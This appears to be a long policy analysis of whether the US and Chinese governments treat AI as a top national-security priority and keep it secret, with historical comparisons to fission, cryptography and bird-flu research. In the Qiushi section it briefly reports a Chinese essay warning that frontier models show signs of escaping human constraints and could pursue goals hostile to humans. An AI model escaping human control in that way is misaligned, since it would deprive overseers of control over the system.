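| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Staff |
| 3 October | Develop an AI curriculum and train staff | Staff |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy with baseline security practices | Protecting government systems |
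| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Testing |

Only one of the eleven is mainly about protecting what AI companies know, but the support it offers is fairly generous. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weak points, help vet its staff, improve the physical security of its data centres and pay for security research that no company could do alone. This support is meant to resemble what the Pentagon already gives arms manufacturers.

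Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", from chips and models to foreign governments' AI policies. This instruction has no deadline, but it may be the most telling one for the claim that AI is a top priority. Spies, satellites and analysts are scarce, so giving one subject more of them normally means giving another fewer. The agencies rank their subjects in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, whose contents are classified. Foreign AI may now rank near the top. If so, the best evidence for the claim is secret, and outsiders will have to infer AI's priority from indirect evidence such as budget totals and what analysts publish.

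NSPM-11's classified annex is only weak evidence that secrecy is increasing, because the memorandum it repealed also had one, which the Biden White House (2024) used for subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, assesses the new memorandum. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military capabilities, finds more continuity than change once the rhetoric is set aside. The Pentagon had been expected to revise its weapons directive anyway. Both writers trace the new and contentious parts, which concern contracts, to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that predates the memorandum.

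Both deadlines have passed, and little has been made public. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised weapons directive by early December, three months after it was due. Outsiders can't tell whether the annex exists. Several of the other products go first to White House officials for review, and the testing methods will be released only "where appropriate", so an agency could have met its deadline without anyone outside knowing. The test range in the computing plan also depends on Congress funding it. Presidential memoranda often have deadlines that agencies miss or that outsiders can't check, so none of this proves indifference. For now, though, NSPM-11 should count as a statement of what the president wants.

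### The CIA and "digital nuclear weapons"

The strongest language from any serving intelligence chief came on 30 June, in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). Ratcliffe recalled discussing frontier models with many of the president's security and economic advisers, and said it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He also said that he had put emerging technologies "right up there with China as our top priority" when he became director, and that this had not changed in eighteen months.

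Taken literally, that puts AI in the CIA's top two, but Ratcliffe's category is broader than AI. It includes quantum computing and biotechnology, and his examples range from battlefield drones in Ukraine to the rescue of an airman in Iran. Near the end of the speech, he singled out AI as a field in which the CIA "must excel". He was speaking to government officials and their suppliers at a trade event run by Amazon's cloud business. An intelligence chief who wants suppliers to bring the CIA their best products has good reason to tell them how much their work matters.

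The nuclear comparison is odd because nothing else in the speech follows from it. A government with a new kind of nuclear weapon would restrict who could make it, who could know about it and where it could go. Ratcliffe did say that adversaries were working to steal American advances and that the president looked to the CIA as a safeguard, but he then turned to buying technology faster. A purchase for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. He wants to finish most purchases within six months, and he said the agency had completed nearly 400 in half a year. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology," he said.

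The reorganisation Ratcliffe described fits that reading. The CIA has turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity, data and computing but no longer offensive hacking or open-source intelligence. It has made its Center for Cyber Intelligence a mission centre, one of the agency's main operating units. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. These changes come with staff and authority, and Ratcliffe insisted that they went beyond the organisation chart. All of them should help the agency use AI, but none creates a unit whose main job is AI, or one whose job is to keep American model weights out of Chinese hands.

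### Money, staff and a new command

Spending should help show whether AI is a real priority, but the published figures are old and hard to interpret. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026, published in mid-2025, was the first with a separate section for autonomous systems. It included $13.4 billion for them, about 1.4 per cent of the roughly $960 billion total, mostly for drones in the air and at sea. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with the frontier AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even if it had spent the full $800 million in one year, that would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the request. Spending on autonomous systems and the frontier contracts has probably risen since. The government publishes total intelligence budgets but not how much of them goes to AI.

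AI's low share of the budget is weaker evidence of low priority than it would be for ships or missiles. The Pentagon pays for the whole development of an aircraft carrier, but private investors paid to develop the frontier models, and the government buys access to them. In his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz essays, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes a security establishment that runs on AI infrastructure it does not own. He writes that the United States is among the largest customers for a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". On his account, the government could depend heavily on frontier AI while spending very little on it. A higher priority would add spending on the expensive things that companies won't pay for, such as the high-security computing centres in the NSPM-11 plan.

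Staff figures have a similar weakness. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million military and civilian personnel. Like Haugh's count of NSA analysts who use language models, this figure shows that AI has become an ordinary office tool. It doesn't show that AI is a top national-security priority, just as widespread access to email doesn't show that email is one. A count of the people assigned to study foreign AI, or to help American companies defend theirs, would be much better evidence, but no agency has published one.

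The largest new organisation of 2026 is about drones. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would combine the armed forces' scattered work on unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable. The Pentagon intends to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October. It was due to consult Congress by the end of December on the legal powers it needs. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

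The new command has a senior commander, a date, and new career fields for the people who will do the work, which shows that the Pentagon takes drones seriously. Its stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and win "the cost exchange", meaning that a drone should cost less than whatever it destroys or whatever the enemy fires at it. AI makes such drones more useful, but the software that steers one is very different from a frontier model in a data centre. The command therefore shows the priority given to a different, or at least neighbouring, technology, and is not good evidence for the priority claim about AI.

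### Using AI and guarding it

Nearly everything above is evidence of interest in using AI. An agency can want a technology very badly without wanting to keep it secret, as the armed forces' demand for commercial satellite images shows. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a trial that uses AI for clerical work within the secrecy system. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that in the memo behind the trial, the officials in charge attributed "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission to outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information.

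The clearest case of the Pentagon accepting a real loss over AI was also a dispute about how it could use the technology. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the models for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The dispute suggests that the Pentagon cares a great deal about frontier AI, since it would not have gone this far over something trivial, but its aim was the freedom to use the models as it liked. Meanwhile, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was working with Anthropic to test Mythos.

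NSPM-11 turned the lesson of that dispute into a general rule that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Suppliers risk losing government business under the rule, but it gives officials no new power over what they publish.

Concern about protecting AI is growing but started low. ODNI's page on AI in March did not mention it. By June, a presidential memorandum had assigned a task on it, the CIA director had mentioned it briefly in a speech, and an export restriction had cut off customers. Of the agencies, the NSA has the most reason to care, because its job includes defending networks and it has seen what Mythos can do to them. But a company that accepts the NSA's help under NSPM-11 gets better security and better warnings while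 keeping its weights and training methods as its own trade secrets.

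## How high does AI rank for China's leadership, and what does China keep secret about it?

China's leaders call AI a strategic technology, and most of their public statements about it concern industry. They want factories, hospitals and government offices to use it, preferably on Chinese chips and software. In 2026 the authorities began to limit where AI engineers may travel, who may buy AI companies and which AI technology may leave the country. Yet they still let companies publish the weights of their strongest models, so anyone abroad can download them.

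### What the leadership has published

The best public evidence of Xi Jinping's own view is a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. Roughly every six weeks, the Politburo, about two dozen of the Communist Party's most senior officials, hears an expert lecture on one subject, followed by a speech from Xi. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the state-media summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and a translators' note says the only earlier session on AI was in October 2018. At that rate, the Politburo would have studied about fifty other subjects in between.

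Xi told the Politburo that China should "win superiority in the field of AI" and be "strongly oriented toward applications". He spent most of the speech on chips, basic research, data, education and industry, then called the risks unprecedented and asked for systems to monitor them, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The state news agency's summary doesn't mention the armed forces or foreigners stealing Chinese models. Xi may have discussed both, because DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* points out that no fuller account of the session is public. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, concluded that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had pushed AI to the top of China's technology policy, which is a much lower rank than the top of its security policy.

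China's closest counterpart to the American threat assessment is *China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper issued on 12 May 2025 by the State Council Information Office, the government's publicity arm. *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto, 2025), an analysis for a Japanese defence ministry institute, calls it the first such document China has made public. The white paper is an authoritative account of official thinking, but it explains policy to readers at home and abroad and sets few tasks.

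According to The Diplomat (2025), the white paper treats "political security", meaning the Party's hold on power, as the fundamental task. It places AI among newer concerns, along with cyberspace, biosecurity and public health. The headline of Trivium China's note, *New white paper makes AI central to natsec* (2025), is hard to reconcile with that ranking. Goto stresses how broadly China defines national security, so AI's inclusion alone is weak evidence that it is a high priority. The ranking does suggest that AI could become a higher priority if Chinese leaders came to fear it as a threat to Party rule, for example through fake videos or mass unemployment, even if they didn't believe they were in a race for superintelligence.

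The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 matters more than the white paper because ministries and provinces have to act on it. The national legislature passed it in March 2026. Its drafters promised "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) reports that it is also the first major national policy document to mention AGI. The mention matters because American policymakers still disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI. But the drafters may have mentioned AGI as only one research goal among many, and the mention doesn't show that China has a programme to build it. The plan is good evidence that AI is a top national priority, but much weaker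 evidence that it is a top *national-security* priority.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, explained its next steps on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies may try products under looser rules, according to Phoenix New Media's *China Fits AI With a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Developers are to disclose risks, incidents and software flaws. China still has no single national law on AI, according to Caixin's *China to Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). Wang's statement is official, but it should count for less than the plan itself because it comes from a mid-ranking official describing work in progress.

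The most alarming language came two weeks later in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post about Chinese reactions to the essay, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist, believes no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and that Qing did not call for slowing down.

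*Qiushi*'s editors evidently did not regard the passage as a slip, since they reran it eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Beijing's AI safety framework already contained a related warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Still, the frightening sentence is a small part of a long essay on international cooperation. Qing also accuses "certain countries" of turning AI into a security issue and urges governments not to stretch the idea of national security. That complaint is aimed at American export controls, and outsiders can learn little from it about how far Beijing stretches the idea at home.

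### What the armed forces want

Chinese military theorists have expected AI to change war since well before ChatGPT. They use the word "intelligentised" for warfare in which AI helps steer weapons, sort intelligence and advise commanders, and regard it as the stage after mechanised and computer-networked war. The government's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as "on the horizon". In 2022 Xi told the Party congress that the armed forces should develop unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities faster. These statements show a strong military interest in AI, but much of that interest is in drones, sensors and command software, so they are weak evidence of interest in frontier models in particular.

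Procurement records are better evidence, because a unit that publishes a tender has a use in mind and money to spend. Cole McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown examined nearly 3,000 AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers were prominent, but many younger private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding about a dozen People's Liberation Army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters also described a paper by researchers in Xi'an who said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

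None of this shows that a Chinese unit has used such a system in the field. A tender shows only what the military wants to buy, and academics who hope for military funding have reasons to make their systems sound useful. The records may also miss much of the military's use of AI. The weights of DeepSeek's models are free, so a unit with its own computers can install one without buying anything, and the armed forces don't advertise their most sensitive purchases. A dozen tenders are therefore consistent with either light or heavy use.

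The Pentagon reports to Congress each year on China's military. Since 2022 it has described a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which commanders would use large amounts of data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models. These reports draw on secret intelligence, but the Pentagon writes them for the legislators who approve its budget, so it has little incentive to understate China's progress.

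The Chinese military's budget and organisation are less informative. The government publishes a yearly defence total but no separate figure for AI. In April 2024 the armed forces replaced their Strategic Support Force with separate forces for cyberspace, space and information networks. The new structure may help them use AI, but it mainly concerns networks and data.

### How Chinese secrecy law works

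China's Law on Guarding State Secrets defines a state secret as a matter that bears on "national security and interests", that officials have designated by a legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time. The legislature revised the law in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. The law sets three levels of secrecy, with usual limits of 30, 20 and 10 years. Party and government bodies designate the secrets. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels, while city governments can use only the lower two. A national secrecy administration works with the ministries to list what each field should protect.

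The law covers science and technology, among other subjects. Separate rules from 2015 allow officials to classify a technical matter if its release could weaken China's defences or reduce its international competitiveness in science and technology. A new way to train models cheaply could plausibly meet the second condition even if it had no military use.

The 2024 revision also added "work secrets" to the law. These are matters that an agency produces or obtains in its work that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if disclosed. The nearest American equivalent is controlled unclassified information. A regulator's notes on a company's unreleased model could easily qualify, since nearly any leak from a regulator has some adverse effect.

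Secrecy rules reach private companies in several ways.

- **Contracts:** a company that takes on secret government work has to pass a review. Its employees who handle secrets need permission to travel abroad, and face limits on new jobs and travel for a period after they leave.
- **Combined data:** the 2024 revision requires safeguards for data that becomes secret when someone combines it, even if each piece is harmless.
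- **Espionage law:** since 2023 the counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security and interests, whether or not an official has marked them secret.
- **Software flaws:** under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must tell the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may pass an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker.

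The espionage law probably does the most to keep people quiet. An engineer can't assume that a training method is safe to discuss with a foreign colleague just because it isn't marked secret, since a court could later decide that the method affected national interests. The rule on software flaws gives the state an early look at flaws that Chinese companies find in their own products, so it matters more as AI models get better at finding them.

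The United States classifies information when its disclosure could damage national security, while Chinese officials can also act to protect the country's "interests", including its competitiveness. A Chinese company that disagrees has no independent court or opposition party to turn to.

Chinese officials are not publicly known to have declared the weights or methods of a private company's commercial model a state secret, though they could have done so without announcing it. They may also see little need to, because companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must already register with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, which gives officials many chances to ask for what they want.

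### Tighter control of people, companies and exports

Chinese authorities have put their firmest limits on people's travel. Since early 2026 they have restricted foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *China Restricts Foreign Travel for AI Specialists and Their Families* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. By late September they had begun telling some AI and chipmaking executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the restrictions to extend to more people. In a broader measure on 15 September, the government imposed exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

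Such limits help guard the algorithmic secrets that engineers know, but they also have a downside for China. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers may now choose between staying in China for good and leaving early in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list.

The government has also intervened in ownership. After Meta bought the AI company Manus for $2 billion, Beijing forced it to undo the purchase, as InternetUA also reports. Officials had worried that technology and talent would leave with the company, and they later moved to limit American investment in sensitive fields. One case doesn't establish a general policy, but this one meets the test of accepting commercial losses, because investors lost a large sale and other founders learned that they might not be able to sell to Americans either.

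Next, on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Officials and experts who spoke to China Daily for *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) were more direct and presented it as a way to protect national security and core technology.

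The draft treats some ways of sharing a model very differently from others. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describe the general scheme, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the bans.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment in the October 2026 draft |
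|---|---|
| Let foreigners use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface | No export control |
| Publish a model openly | Automatic licence |
| Install a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad | Export control applies |
| Export the core technology of a model trained on key sensitive state data | Ban |
| Export the core technology of an AI agent that serves defence, core government work or critical information systems | Ban |

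The two bans are the closest thing in the public record to a Chinese rule about secret AI. They cover systems that contain the state's own data or do the state's own work, which governments everywhere protect. They would not apply to an ordinary commercial model, so they fit only the weak reading of the classification claim.

A separate rule on advance registration took effect on the day the ministries published the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Less than a week later, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Registration gives officials notice of a release and a procedure they could later use to delay or refuse it, though registration doesn't itself stop a release. Officials could also make an automatic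 licence conditional without any new law.

### Open weights and AI for the whole economy

For now, Chinese companies are openly releasing models that a worried security agency might prefer to keep secret. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. DeepSeek released the full version of V4 Pro in August, and Zhipu, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.3. All three companies published their models' weights (Zhou Li, *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, 2026).

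GLM-5.3 is the most interesting of these for judging secrecy. According to Zhou, it scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of how well models reason about software flaws, and did better than Anthropic's Mythos 5. A single test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking overall. But American officials restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June because of this kind of skill, while Zhipu released its model for anyone to download. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have even presented openness as a benefit to security, because defenders can inspect an open model, modify it and run it themselves.

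The policy has worked commercially. Phoenix New Media cites a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face that found Chinese open models had 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over the past year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Qwen. At the same press conference in November, Wang said that China would keep encouraging open AI development throughout the five-year plan.

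China's main domestic AI policy is "AI Plus", which aims to put AI into ordinary work across the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The planning agency is now adding detail to the plans for key industries, according to Securities Times' *Improving the "AI Plus" Policy System* (2026). Broad secrecy would make the adoption targets harder to meet, which gives some of China's most powerful economic officials a reason to resist it.

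### A security race or an economic plan?

Some analysts think China is moving toward a race for AI supremacy in which security officials will set the terms. Xi wants superiority, the five-year plan mentions AGI, and the state now treats private engineers as strategic assets. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes how Chinese companies are also trying to build AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If Chinese leaders expect that work to succeed, they have the same motive for secrecy that Aschenbrenner attributes to Americans.

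On the other reading, Beijing mainly wants growth, industrial strength and independence from foreign suppliers, and uses security rules to protect those aims. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and companies did not take the prospect of AGI very seriously. jacquesthibs now sees a middle position, in which Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in an AI far beyond human ability. People with that view would want very good models in wide use, and would worry less about a rival getting there a few months earlier.

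The travel limits are consistent with a secret race, but also with a government that only fears Meta will hire its best engineers. The published weights are better evidence, because a security-led race should have stopped companies from releasing them by now. The *AI 2027* scenario had China's leader starting to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, but that summer Chinese companies were publishing their best models online.

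The open release of Chinese models doesn't settle whether China will become more secretive about AI. A country that is somewhat behind loses little by publishing, gains users and undercuts its rivals' prices. American chip rules also make it harder for Chinese companies to serve the world from their own data centres, and letting foreigners run the models on their own machines partly gets around the chip shortage. Both advantages would shrink if China took a clear lead. The evidence so far supports an economic explanation of Beijing's current approach, but it is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do with a model well ahead of anything in the United States. The case for a coming wave of Chinese secrecy would be much weaker if the authorities let a Chinese company publish such a model, and much stronger if they stopped the release or the company quietly kept its best model to itself after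 registering.

### What neither government can see

Outsiders can't observe the decisions that matter most. The Party doesn't publish what its top leaders say to each other about AI or what the Ministry of State Security tells them. Outsiders also don't know whether Chinese companies hold back stronger models than the ones they release, how much computing power the armed forces have for AI, or whether officials have ever asked a company not to publish. No such requests are publicly known, which is some evidence that they are rare, but outsiders wouldn't know about a successful one.

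Chinese analysts have trouble interpreting American actions for similar reasons. American agencies are setting up a classified process for testing the hacking ability of new models, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to a chosen group. A Chinese analyst might conclude that Washington has a new weapon and is hiding how good it is. Likewise, an American analyst who learns that DeepSeek's engineers can't travel freely might conclude that DeepSeek is working for the Chinese army. Either conclusion could be wrong, and the analysts have no way to check.

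Both governments have reason to lean toward higher estimates of each other's AI projects, because an analyst who underestimates a rival's project risks a disaster and a ruined career, while overestimating it usually just costs the government money. Higher estimates give each side reason to protect more of its own work, which leaves the other with less information. Travel limits make this worse, because conference conversations are one of the few ways researchers can learn what their foreign colleagues believe. Trump's June order to collect more intelligence on foreign AI might correct some errors, but if Chinese officials detect the collection, it will confirm their reasons for keeping engineers at home.

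At a summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Phoenix New Media. After meeting Xi again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's own record of that meeting is short and adds little, jacquesthibs notes. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it what AI systems the other is training.

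## How long did security agencies take to act on earlier technologies?

The US and Chinese governments make their most important decisions about AI in private, so predictions of future decisions have to rely partly on how states treated earlier technologies. The table shows how long three steps took after a breakthrough became public: the government setting up a dedicated office or programme, the White House or federal government issuing a general directive, and people outside government becoming subject to secrecy rules that carry penalties.

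| Breakthrough made public | Office or programme | Directive from the top | Binding secrecy for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, January 1939 | Uranium Committee, October 1939 (9 months); Manhattan Project, August 1942 (3 years 7 months) | Roosevelt agrees to a larger programme, October 1941 (2 years 9 months) | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 (7 years 7 months) |
| Public-key cryptography, November 1976 | NSA, founded in 1952 (no delay) | Order on classified information that covers grant holders, April 1982 (5 years 5 months) | Secrecy order on one invention, about April 1978 (1 year 5 months); withdrawn two months later |
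| Airborne H5N1 flu, September 2011 | Biosecurity advisory board, founded in 2004 (no delay) | Federal policy on risky research, March 2012 (6 months) | None in the United States |
| Deep learning for images, October 2012 | Project Maven, April 2017 (4 years 6 months) | Executive order on AI, February 2019 (6 years 4 months) | None known for company research |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | NSA AI Security Center, September 2023 (10 months) | Executive order on AI, October 2023 (11 months); security memorandum, October 2024 (1 year 11 months) | None known for company research |

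Only fission led to lasting secrecy rules for a whole field, and those rules came a year after atomic bombs destroyed two cities. For cryptography and flu research, an office already existed and officials reacted sooner, but they achieved much less. The table has two rows for AI because nobody can yet say which of its breakthroughs, if any, corresponds to fission.

### Nuclear fission

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, they sustain a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. German chemists discovered this splitting, called fission, in December 1938, and the news reached American physicists the next month.

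The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. This was the first official secrecy in the field, and it came at the inventor's request, years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. In early 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, began asking other physicists to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, said "Nuts!" to the idea.

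By the end of March Szilard's group had a workable scheme. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. They also needed publications to raise money for nuclear power, and a mistaken American news release had convinced them that the most important facts were already getting out. After the French published their next results in April 1939, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

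American officials were slow to act on fission, and even a new committee with the president's backing evidently mattered little for two years. The Navy heard about fission in March 1939 and asked for updates. That October, after a letter from Albert Einstein, President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. It received its first funding, $6,000, in February 1940, according to the government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. When Leo Szilard raised secrecy with the committee in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of research on Szilard from an institute that studies AI risk, concludes that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

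The scientists did censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged for journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about June, but both describe the system as voluntary and very effective. German troops were overrunning France at the time. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

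Withholding the papers may have affected the war. Columbia held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down inside a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. MIRI thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but notes that the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The secrecy was also a clue to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer carried work on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

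The US government began spending heavily on the atomic bomb after receiving a credible estimate that it would work. In the summer of 1941, American science officials learned that British scientists considered a uranium bomb feasible. Roosevelt agreed to a larger programme that autumn, and the Army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project. Until then, the bomb had been a minor part of war research. By November 1941, the government had approved about $300,000 for sixteen uranium projects, while one radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a budget of several million dollars.

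During World War II, officials could impose secrecy on people who worked for the Manhattan Project and on individual patent applications. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created permanent rules for the whole field, under which nuclear-weapons information is secret from the moment it exists.

### Cryptography

Until the 1970s the NSA had a near-monopoly on advanced American work in cryptography, the science of codes. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who wrote a history of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine, found that the NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material. British codebreakers had discovered much the same technique several years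 earlier, and their government kept it secret until 1997.

In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' society that published Hellman's work that the society might be breaking arms-export law. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), he gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer judged publication lawful but told Hellman the university couldn't go to jail for him. Hellman presented the work that October on behalf of two students, and the government took no action.

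Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the proposal failed. The government could act faster under existing law. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the invention's principles to anyone except federal agents, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons and no end date. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

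The NSA also tried to use research grants, reviewing proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder of basic research. Its reviewers missed the importance of the proposal that paid for RSA, which became one of the world's most widely used encryption systems, and approved it because Ronald Rivest had described the project in very general terms. In December 1980 the foundation made another of RSA's inventors, Leonard Adleman, agree to withhold any results that might need classifying for up to 60 days while they were reviewed. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

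A study group made up of academics and the NSA's top lawyer then rejected a compulsory review system and proposed a voluntary one. Authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein thought this arrangement suited cryptography unusually well because only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency reviewing them understood the subject. Even so, Inman recalled that the system "fell apart" after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

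The NSA had more success influencing encryption products than influencing what was published. It wanted the national encryption standard to use a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, and settled with IBM on 56 bits, which made messages easier to crack than a 64-bit key would have. During the 1990s the main dispute shifted to exports of encryption products. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) describes how companies won looser export rules by 2000, as the market became global and much of the software became open-source. From the mid-1990s the NSA was also helping to secure private networks, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

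Inman later said that foreigners had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he feared, and that he would now want it in commercial use quickly. He had come to accept something like Hellman's original argument that weak commercial codes were a security threat. An agency's first reaction to a breakthrough may therefore be a poor guide to what it will want twenty years later.

### Bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people. By 2011, however, it had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a model for humans. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September, before publishing them.

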